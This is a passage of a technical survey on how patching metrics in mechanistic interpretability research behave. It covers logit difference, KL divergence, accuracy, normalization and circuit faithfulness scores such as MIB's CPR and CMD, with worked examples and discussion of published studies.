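DirKL = KL(P_corrupted ‖ P_patched) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched).

Subtracting the second term keeps an edge from scoring highly just because it moves the output away from both reference runs.

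The circuits from the two metrics recovered similar shares of the steering effect. On Gemma, the researchers also tried ignoring token positions where the clean and corrupted distributions were close. A cut-off of 1 reduced the positions from 153,896 to 31,100 and made the circuits slightly better. A cut-off of 5 left 2,423 positions and made the circuits slightly worse.

Algebra explains much of the agreement. Writing out both divergences and collecting the terms that depend on the patched run gives

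DirKL = Σ (P_clean(t) − P_corrupted(t)) · z_patched(t) + constant,

summing over every token t. The normalizing term of the softmax cancels because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Directional KL is therefore a weighted logit difference. Each token's weight is the amount of probability it gains or loses between the corrupted and clean runs.

In the earlier example with "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the weights are 0.89, −0.89 and 0, so the patch that raised the logit difference by 2 would raise directional KL by 1.78. When two answers account for most of the change between the runs, logit difference and directional KL must rank patches in nearly the same order. The steering result therefore supports using logit difference over the more complex directional KL, but it isn't evidence about whether logit difference agrees with ordinary KL, whose normalizing term doesn't cancel.

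Something similar holds for a probability metric in current use. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False", but it first restricts the softmax to those two tokens. If d is the logit difference, this score equals

(exp(d) − 1) / (exp(d) + 1),

which always rises with d. On a single prompt, it ranks patches into the same run exactly as logit difference does. It still flattens at both ends, so averages over prompts can differ. It also omits changes in any other token, just as logit difference does. Disagreements of the kind that arise when "the" competes with "Mary" can't occur between these two metrics.

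### Newer and larger models

None of these later studies repeats the head-by-head comparison of probability, logit difference and KL divergence. Researchers working on newer models have mostly used a single metric, including for factual recall, where the choice of metric changed the conclusion in GPT-2 XL.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked positions instead of always predicting the next token. Like Meng and colleagues, it measured probability and restored windows of layers, the settings that made the last subject token stand out most in GPT-2 XL. In all four models, it found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The result may well hold under logit difference, but confirming that would require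 repeating the measurements with that metric.

The study did control for one effect of using probability. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, but this could have been only because they were less confident in the right answers, so the researchers grouped facts by their clean probability. The peak was still weaker in every group.

By contrast, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) used logit difference to study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compared the logit of "Virginia" with that of "Milan". A component that detected an American road, but not which state it was in, would raise this score. Using an alternative such as "Ohio" instead of "Milan" would largely cancel that contribution. The two studies differ in both model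 and metric, so comparing their maps wouldn't isolate the effect of either.

Punzo and colleagues compared metrics before they began patching. Besides the average logit difference and a probability difference, they tried averaging only the highest-scoring animate and inanimate nouns, in case hundreds of irrelevant words diluted the signal. They kept the full average partly because it was stable across their models. They compared the metrics only on clean and corrupted prompts, so their results show how well each metric separates the two, but not which heads would look important under it.

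Metrics can also disagree about how much a known group of heads matters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) disabled groups of heads together to test them. For one group in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the standardized effects on the loss and on the target token's logit differed by a factor of 25. The logit fell sharply, while the loss changed much less. The paper suggests that later layers partly rebuild the missing output. But disabling the heads could also lower many logits together, which would produce the same pattern without any rebuilding, because the loss depends on the target's logit relative to the others. Subtracting the mean logit from the target's logit would help distinguish the two explanations.

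A comparison of metrics also needs to show how much the list of important components varies when the metric stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the copied tokens were and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits contained different edges, even across repeats with equally common tokens, but performed much the same computation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the token-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

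Two metrics can yield equally faithful circuits that share only some of their edges, so the similar scores in the steering study don't establish that logit difference and directional KL picked the same components. If two metrics do pick different edges, the difference may be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same metric. Repeating the test on fresh prompts would be most informative for heads like 11.10, which missed the threshold by a third of a standard deviation.

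## What do accuracy and answer agreement show that continuous scores do not?

Accuracy and rank are discrete metrics, so a patch can change the logits a lot without changing either metric, as long as the right answer neither overtakes another token nor falls behind one. Top-k accuracy is looser and requires only that the right answer be among the k highest-scoring tokens. Agreement compares the answers of a patched run or a circuit with the intact model's answers instead of the correct ones, so a prompt counts as a match even when both give the same wrong answer.

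*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed language models, calls accuracy a capability metric and contrasts it with distance metrics, which measure how much a model differs from the original. Agreement belongs with the distance metrics. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) report that the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama evaluated Boolean expressions with 82% accuracy and that a circuit with 1,041 of its 3.9 million edges reached 79.25%. Yet the circuit matched the model's answer on only 90% of prompts. If both always answered "True" or "False", only the model was right on about 6.4% of prompts and only the circuit on about 3.6%, but comparing their accuracies shows just the net loss of 2.75 points.

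Both metrics also depend on which tokens count as possible answers. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats any positive task score as a correct answer. If the score is the logit difference between two names, this rule ignores every other token, and a broken circuit that picks between the names at random would be right half the time. An exact match is too strict when many answers are valid, as in the greater-than task. Bhaskar and colleagues instead measured how similarly the model and the circuit ranked the 100 possible year endings.

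### Three heads and one threshold

Suppose the logit difference in a corrupted run starts at −2.5, and a researcher patches in three heads one after another. Each head adds 1 to the logit difference.

| Heads patched | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 0 |
| A | −1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | −0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 1 |

Accuracy gives head C all the credit, although the three heads do the same thing. If the researcher patched them in the order C, B, A, head A would get the credit instead. If the researcher patched each head separately into the corrupted run, as in a typical heatmap, none of them would get any. If the corrupted run started at a logit difference of −0.5, each head would flip the answer by itself and get full credit.

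Averaging over prompts smooths the result but doesn't remove the distortion. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference flips the answer only on prompts that start between −1 and 0. Suppose the starting values follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding 1 raises accuracy by about 4 points, while adding 3 raises it by about 36. The stronger head looks nine times as important although it adds only three times as much, much as it would if measured by probability.

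Rank changes in more cases than accuracy does, but the size of the change depends on how closely the logits are spaced. Raising the answer's logit by 1 might move it past 400 tokens in the middle of the ranking, but past one or none near the top. One prompt where the answer moves from rank 900 to rank 500 therefore affects the mean rank more than 100 prompts where it moves from second to first.

### Searching for a circuit and checking one

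Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory patching, a researcher usually patches components one at a time to see which might belong to a circuit. Thresholds mislead here because most behaviours depend on many partial contributions. In confirmatory patching, the researcher tests whether a proposed circuit is complete, typically by corrupting everything outside it at once and checking whether the behaviour persists. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploration and a wide range of prompts for confirmation.

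Accuracy can suit confirmatory experiments, where the researcher may want to know whether the model still gets the answer right. Accuracy measured over the full vocabulary also avoids the false positive that logit difference gives when a denoising patch flattens the output.

A yes-or-no measure such as accuracy can also reveal severe failures. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG, which ranks edges with gradients, and cut its circuits to the same size as ACDC's. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%.

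Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less in confirmatory work, since all metrics should agree on whether a circuit is right. That is plausible for a circuit that fails outright, but less clear for two circuits that both work fairly well.

### Do continuous scores favour the circuit that agrees more?

Geng and colleagues tested this in their October 2026 comparison of equal-sized circuits on four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion. They found the circuits with ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler relative of EAP-IG) and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task and discarded duplicate circuits.

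They then scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 validation prompts and measured its agreement with the intact model on 100 different test prompts. Both times, they replaced signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, which they call resampling. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with lower KL divergence also had lower agreement.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked by KL | Average loss of agreement in those pairs |
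|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

These rates include pairs with equal agreement, which can't be misranked. Excluding these ties, KL misranked about 21% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Most of the mistakes were small. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. Each test prompt ran with three different sets of replacement activations, giving 300 answers per circuit on every task except acronyms, so a loss of 0.67 points on those tasks is two answers.

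Differences that small may disappear or reverse on a new set of prompts. Suppose two circuits would agree with the model on 98% and 97% of prompts in the long run. If their mistakes were independent, the worse circuit would come out ahead on a sample of 100 prompts about a quarter of the time. Real circuits share many mistakes, which makes their order more stable, but noise in the test probably causes some of the misranking. A useful baseline would be how often two circuits change order when ranked by agreement on the test prompts instead of the validation prompts, but the study doesn't report this.

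The greater-than results fit this explanation. KL misranked 100 of 435 circuit pairs from EAP-IG and 73 of 435 from Edge-SP. Circuits from both methods averaged over 99.6% on the test. KL misranked only 23 of 435 pairs from EAP, whose circuits averaged 95.8%, which left more room for real differences.

The similar overall rates for the three metrics hide differences between tasks. Adding up the study's counts for the four discovery methods gives these rates of misranking:

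| Task | KL divergence | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 22.2% | 16.0% | 20.7% |
| Greater-than | 14.1% | 16.6% | 9.0% |
| Docstring | 21.5% | 19.9% | 28.8% |
| Acronym | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |

On IOI and greater-than, the best score is the one closest to the behavioural test. The sign of the logit difference determines which of two names ranks higher, so it is unsurprising that logit difference did best on IOI. For greater-than, Geng and colleagues replaced agreement with a check that the predicted year came after the starting year. Probability difference, which compares the total probability of valid and invalid years, is close to that check. (A circuit that always answered "99" would pass it perfectly, which is a reason to prefer real agreement where possible.)

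Logit difference did much worse on ten further tasks in small models that other researchers had trained to contain known circuits. It misranked 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference. These tasks had 11 to 64 possible answers, and logit difference was calculated by subtracting the average logit of all the wrong answers. The logit of one wrong answer can rise enough to change the model's answer while barely changing that average.

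The three scores often failed on different pairs, which supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to compute several. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits with the missing signals replaced by average activations or zeros. KL gave the better score to the worse circuit in 34% of comparisons across all three kinds of replacement on the pretrained-model tasks, excluding ties in agreement. When all three scores favored the same circuit, that circuit was the worse one in 21% of comparisons.

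### Is the altered context to blame?

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The replaced signals give the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't get in the intact model. A circuit might then score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it captures what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points, half of them from the pretrained-model tasks. They put back some of the intact model's signals and checked whether KL now ranked the circuit with the higher original agreement first. For each pair, they tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible groups of connections down to 5%. In 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the order on both the validation and the test prompts. For 60 pairs, a 5% selection was enough.

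This shows that KL's ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but it is weaker evidence that those signals caused the mistakes. The search made up to 50 attempts to reverse each pair's order. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. The reversals also held on the test prompts, so they probably weren't a quirk of the validation prompts, but many arbitrary changes to the signals might reverse a close ranking. The study did not run the same search on pairs that KL had ranked correctly, which would have shown how easily the search turns correct orders into wrong ones.

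The altered context alone also can't explain why KL and agreement gave different results in the main comparison, because both were measured on circuits running with resampled signals.

KL divergence and answer agreement can disagree even when neither is distorted, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose only two answers are possible. One circuit lowers the probability of the model's answer from 52% to 48%, which changes the answer but gives a KL divergence of 0.003. Another lowers it from 95% to 60%, which leaves the answer unchanged but gives a divergence of 0.33, about 100 times as large. The first circuit scores better on KL divergence, and the second scores better on answer agreement.

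The study shows that a better KL score doesn't guarantee better answer agreement, and that switching to logit difference or probability difference doesn't fix this. It doesn't show that the circuit chosen using KL is the worse explanation of the model, because, as Geng and colleagues note, a circuit can match the model's answers through a different mechanism.

Research on compressed models suggests that KL tracks changed answers well when the rates of changed answers differ enough and the conditions are fixed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed answers differed by at least 10%. Ranking by KL put 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order when the original model and the text were the same, but 8.1% when the text differed. The same average divergence can come from small changes on many tokens or large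 changes on a few, and the two patterns change different numbers of answers. Compression changes a model less than removing most of its edges does, so the 0.2% may not carry over to circuits.

### Agreement on the model's mistakes

High agreement can also be uninformative when the model is nearly always right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a related study by several of the same researchers, found that GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always ranked the right name higher would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes.

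The 26-head IOI circuit recovered nearly all of the model's average logit difference when activations outside the circuit were set to their averages. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of the prompts the model got wrong. Circuits found by three automated methods that used KL divergence reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors.

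KL rewards a circuit for copying the model's mistakes, but in practice the reward can be small. Suppose the model prefers "John" by 0.5 logits and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 0.5. With only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.12. If this happened on all 884 of the model's errors, it would add only 0.001 to the average divergence over all prompts. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement with the model on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

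The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce fewer of a model's wrong answers than its right ones. On a set of science questions, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Models also tend to choose wrong answers by small margins, so any disturbance can flip them. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins shrank or reversed some of the gaps on science questions, but on IOI the 26-head circuit still matched 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

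Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. They added outputs from omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Because the model made only 225 errors, overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%.

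The larger circuit didn't reproduce more of GPT-2's errors simply by making more mistakes. When the original circuit was biased towards the repeated name until it lost as many right answers as the larger one, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3%. Some of the heads added to form the larger circuit carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with its value for "snack", the larger circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. GPT-2's choice of who receives the object evidently depends in part on what the object is, and the original circuit leaves out this influence.

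## How are patching scores normalized, and what do values below 0 or above 1 mean?

A patching effect of 2 logits is hard to judge without knowing how much the corruption changed the output. If the corrupted prompt lowers the logit difference by 6, the patch undoes a third of the change. If it lowers it by 20, the patch undoes only a tenth. Researchers therefore often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

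normalized effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Zhang and Nanda report every logit difference on this scale. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference at its corrupted-run value, and a score of 1 means the patch restored it to its clean-run value.

Dividing all 144 average effects in a single heatmap by the same gap leaves their order unchanged, and the same heads still pass a cut-off measured in standard deviations. Normalizing matters when a researcher compares effects across prompts, tasks or models.

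Normalization gives different metrics the same endpoints, but it doesn't make their other scores agree. In the earlier example with "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the patch closes 24% of the gap in probability, 33% in logit difference, 57% in log-probability and 60% in KL divergence.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

A negative score means that the patch moved the logit difference further from its clean value, which happens when the patch restores a negative component. A score above 1 means that the patch moved the logit difference past its clean value, which can happen when negative components keep their corrupted values.

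In the following example, the corrupted prompt reverses the right answer, so every head's contribution changes sign. The helpful heads together contribute 6 to the logit difference in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. The negative heads contribute −2 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. For simplicity, changing one head does not affect the others.

| Heads restored | Helpful heads | Negative heads | Logit difference | Normalized effect |
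|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted run) | −6 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Negative only | −6 | −2 | −8 | −0.5 |
| Helpful only | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Both (same as clean run) | 6 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

The helpful heads score 1.5 because the negative heads, still acting on the corrupted prompt, are now pushing the same way.

Zhang and Nanda got a score of 1.04 on IOI, slightly above full recovery, when they swapped the second name and then restored the S-inhibition heads. With Gaussian noise, which disrupts the name movers, restoring the same heads gave a score of only 0.49.

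A score near 0.5 can mean different things depending on whether the corrupted run uses a swapped prompt or noise. If the clean run has a logit difference of 4 and the swapped prompt has −4, then 0.5 corresponds to a logit difference of 0, or no preference between the names. If noise lowers the difference from 4 to 0, then 0.5 corresponds to a difference of 2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for the correct name.

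A normalized KL effect can't exceed 1. The clean run's divergence from itself is zero, so the formula becomes

1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted,

and an overshoot lowers the score just as an undershoot does. A KL score of 0.8 therefore doesn't reveal whether the patch restored too little or too much.

### The scale in noising

Noising starts from the clean run, so there are two natural ways to write the score. Keeping the same formula gives a harmless patch a score of 1, and a patch that does as much damage as the corrupted prompt a score of 0. Measuring the damage instead gives

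(LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted),

which is one minus the first score. Overwriting a negative component scores above 1 on the first scale and below 0 on the second. A paper that reports a noising effect of 0.2 has to say which scale it uses, because 0.2 is severe damage on one and mild damage on the other.

The ideal score also depends on which components the researcher patches. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four ways of testing a proposed circuit. The last column below uses the first scale, where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run.

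| Starting run | Patch | Result if the circuit is right | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted activations into the circuit | Behaviour disappears | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean activations into the circuit | Behaviour returns | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupted activations into everything else | Behaviour survives | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean activations into everything else | Behaviour stays absent | 0 |

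Of the two tests with an ideal score of 1, corrupting everything outside the circuit is stricter because it confines the clean signal to the circuit. Pasting clean activations into the circuit lets the signal spread through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

### When the gap is small

On some prompts the corruption barely changes the output, and dividing by such a small gap can produce enormous scores. Here is a head tested on two prompts:

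| | Gap between clean and corrupted | Patching effect | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Average | 3.1 | 1.3 | −0.75 |

Averaging the two normalized effects gives −0.75, which makes this look like a strongly negative head. Dividing the average effect by the average gap from the same data gives 1.3 / 3.1 = 0.42, which makes the head look helpful.

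The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the normalized effects, with each prompt weighted by its gap, so prompt 1 gets 97% of the weight and prompt 2 gets 3%. The mean of ratios weights them equally, so a change of 0.4 logits on a prompt where the corruption did almost nothing outweighs a change of 3 logits on a prompt where it did a lot. If the gap on prompt 2 were −0.2, because the corrupted prompt slightly favoured the right answer, the normalized effect there would be +2 and the mean of ratios would rise to 1.25.

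Dividing every head's average effect by the same average gap keeps the heads in the same order, but a mean of per-prompt ratios can reorder them because it weights the prompts differently.

Miller and colleagues found both problems in the IOI circuit. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before computing this percentage. Computing it on each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. On a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. A prompt would reach 20,000% if the logit difference in favor of "Mary" were 0.01 in the full model and 2 in the circuit.

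The ratio of averages is the safer main figure to report, but it hides how much scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues report that the middle half of scores on the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many prompts. They recommend also reporting the worst case. The median and quartiles of the per-prompt scores would help too, since a few extreme ratios hardly affect them.

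### A metric that divides by probabilities

The sharp arithmetic peak that Zhang and Nanda traced to a tiny denominator came from the metric in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). This metric averages the relative rise in one answer's probability and the relative fall in the other's.

Rewriting the formula shows how strong the exaggeration is. Let a be the rise in the log-probability of the first answer and b the fall in the log-probability of the second. Each relative change is then an exponential minus one, and the score is

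½ · [exp(a) + exp(b)] − 1.

If b is zero, a layer that raises the log-probability by 2 scores 3.2, and one that raises it by 4 scores 26.8, so doubling the effect makes the score about eight times as large. The score has no upper limit but can't fall below −1, so it also makes harmful layers look much less important than helpful ones.

The exaggeration affects the height of the peak more than its location. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis with differences in log-probability, which removes the exponentials, and reached the same conclusions. Zhang and Nanda also found concentrated effects with ordinary metrics. For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, with both logit difference and probability.

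One of the study's controls is harder to interpret because some of the drop it found could come from the formula. To show that GPT-J's MLPs around layers 19 and 20 carry the result of the sum, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of those MLPs dropped dramatically. But if the same formula applies when both answers are identical, a change that raises the first term lowers the second, and the score becomes ½ · [exp(a) + exp(−a)] − 1, where a is the change in the answer's log-probability. For small changes, that is about a²/2. A rise of 0.2 in log-probability would score 0.02 in the control, compared with 0.11 in the main experiment even if the other answer's probability didn't change.

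### From one component to a whole circuit

Researchers use the same kind of ratio to score a complete circuit. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component replaced. If the replacements come from the corrupted prompt, the empty circuit is simply the corrupted run, and f is the normalized effect of restoring the whole circuit at once.

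Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the full model's, m(C) / m(N), without subtracting the empty circuit's score from either. On their scale, 0% means the circuit has no preference between the two answers. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit has −4, a circuit with no preference scores 0% on their scale and 50% on the scale that subtracts the empty circuit's score.

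Leaving out negative components pushes f above 1 for the same reason that restoring only the helpful heads scored 1.5 in the example above.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a faithfulness of 3.48. They studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong structure. "After the politician signed the bill" sounds as though the politician signed the bill, but if the next word is "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that determine which continuation Pythia-70M favours. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts. Features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

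They kept the features with the largest estimated effects and set the others to zero, except in the earliest part of the network. For this type of sentence, their 65 features scored 3.48. For a second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", 155 features scored 0.20. They say the first circuit probably scored so high because it lacks many features that favour the garden-path reading. As they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

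That explanation is plausible, but the score may also reflect small denominators. Hanna and Mueller average the ratio over individual sentences, and their dataset has only 24 of each type. A few sentences on which the full model and the empty circuit behave almost alike could greatly raise the average. The score would move towards 1 under either explanation, because adding enough features turns any circuit into the full model, which scores 1 by definition. Computing the ratio of averages on the same sentences would show how much of the 3.48 is due to small denominators.

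They don't treat either circuit as complete. Getting a score close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in the larger Gemma 2. That was too many to label by hand, so they interpreted only the most influential ones.

### The score depends on what replaces the rest

A faithfulness score describes a circuit together with a way of disabling everything else. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the IOI circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. They did this separately at each token position, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one by one:

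- Disabling individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When they kept the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from single prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads.
- Disabling components at every token position, and not just those outside the circuit's specified positions, gave consistently lower scores.
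- Computing the averages from more prompts gave higher scores.

The first result is the most problematic for the original circuit because this version comes closest to testing the claim Wang and colleagues made, which was about specific connections at specific positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had seen scores above 100%.

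A toy model shows why there may be no correct choice of replacement activation. Researchers compiled the model from a program instead of training it, so they know exactly what it computes. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about both the characters and their positions, but the model uses only the position information from it. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input preserves that information, so the model still works. Replacing it with zeros removes the information, and the model fails. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only when it is tested with zeros.

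Conmy and colleagues counted such connections as part of the correct circuit while searching with activations from other inputs. Miller and colleagues removed these connections from the reference circuit for this toy model and a second one, and all three search algorithms then recovered the circuit perfectly.

On IOI, replacing activations with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, whereas replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and averages if only the choice of name matters. Because the two tests measure different things, a higher percentage on one doesn't mean its circuit is better.

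### Two scores for a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues fixed the prompts and replacements in their benchmark, MIB, so that scores would be comparable. They argue that some researchers had been using faithfulness to find the components that improve performance, while others had been using it to find every component that matters, including negative ones. MIB has a score for each purpose, computed from circuits of many sizes.

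Let C_k be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the model's connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5 at half the sizes and 1.5 at the other half would have a CPR of 1, the same as a perfect match, but a CMD of 0.5.

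In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines. This gives large circuits most of the weight. The 50% circuit counts for 40% of the total, and the full model, which always scores 1, counts for 25%. Circuits with 5% of the connections or fewer, which are the ones a person could hope to understand, together count for about 7%.

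The weighting also explains the scores of random circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits had CPRs of 0.25 to 0.32 and CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75, so a CPR of 0.3 indicates almost no success.

Both scores use logit difference, following Zhang and Nanda's advice. A CMD of 0 therefore means only that the circuits match the model's average preference between two answers.

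### Why one method can score 3.20 and 0.04

On IOI in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one version of the gradient-based method EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits averaged more than three times the faithfulness of a perfect match. It also had a CMD of 0.04, which means an average distance of 0.04 from a perfect match. The two scores come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the connections with the highest signed scores, which leaves out negative ones for as long as possible. For CMD, they keep those with the largest absolute scores, so strong negative connections enter early.

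A CPR far above 1 thus suggests that a method separates helpful connections from harmful ones, but not that its circuits describe the model well. Circuits score higher on CPR when they overshoot the full model's performance, which Conmy and colleagues considered a fault in ACDC's circuits. UGS learns a circuit that matches the full model by minimizing KL divergence from it. On IOI, its CPRs were 0.97 in GPT-2 small and 0.98 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG, but its CMD was only 0.03 in both models.

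One objection to CMD is that it can penalize a method for correctly identifying negative components. In the earlier example, the model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and its negative ones subtract 2. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0. A method that identifies both groups correctly and ranks the helpful group first produces a circuit with f = 6/4 = 1.5, which raises its CMD. Another method that mistakes the negative components for helpful ones and includes them gets f = 1, which counts as perfect under CMD.

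Selecting by absolute score reduces this problem, because negative components then enter according to their strength. But it discards the sign, so getting the sign right doesn't improve a method's CMD. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, suggest this as a reason for their mixed results. Their method, GIM, adjusts gradients to account for components that compensate for one another. It raised the average CPR from 1.56 for EAP-IG to 2.13, and reached 3.54 on IOI in Gemma 2, but its CMD was only comparable to EAP-IG's. They think GIM may be better at distinguishing positive connections from negative ones, which would improve CPR but not CMD.

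CPR and CMD can rank methods in opposite orders. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a method that selects individual neurons had a higher CPR than the simpler edge-based method EAP (1.87 versus 1.00), but EAP matched the model much more closely, with a CMD of 0.09 versus 0.33.

The public leaderboard shows a plain average over tasks. It also shows an average taken after passing each score through the logistic function, so that no task dominates. This compresses high values. Raising a CPR from 0.25 to 1, roughly from random to a full match, adds 0.17 to the transformed score, while raising it from 2.5 to 3.25 adds only 0.04.

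### The scores in a competition

The BlackboxNLP workshop used CPR and CMD for a shared task in 2025, and three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results on test prompts that the teams couldn't see. They considered only models with at least 75% accuracy on a task, which also makes near-zero denominators less likely.

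The best CPRs came from an ensemble that averages the scores of four existing methods. Another submission did especially well on CMD by changing how it selects connections. It resampled the training prompts and dropped connections whose effect kept changing sign. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive connections and chose the rest by absolute score. These are the two submissions' results where both have scores:

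| Task and model | CPR, ensemble | CPR, edge selection | CMD, ensemble | CMD, edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping inconsistent connections and mixing the two kinds of selection makes the circuits behave more like the whole model. The mixing also lets researchers lower CMD without finding a better mechanism. If a circuit's f is above 1, they can reduce the share of positive connections until f is close to 1. Nothing indicates that the team did this, but researchers couldn't tell from a low CMD alone whether a circuit is accurate or just well balanced.

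The differences in CMD are also small. On IOI, the two submissions differ by 0.01, and plain EAP-IG had already reached 0.03 and 0.02, leaving little room for improvement. The ensemble leads by more on multiple choice, but that task's private test set has only 50 questions.

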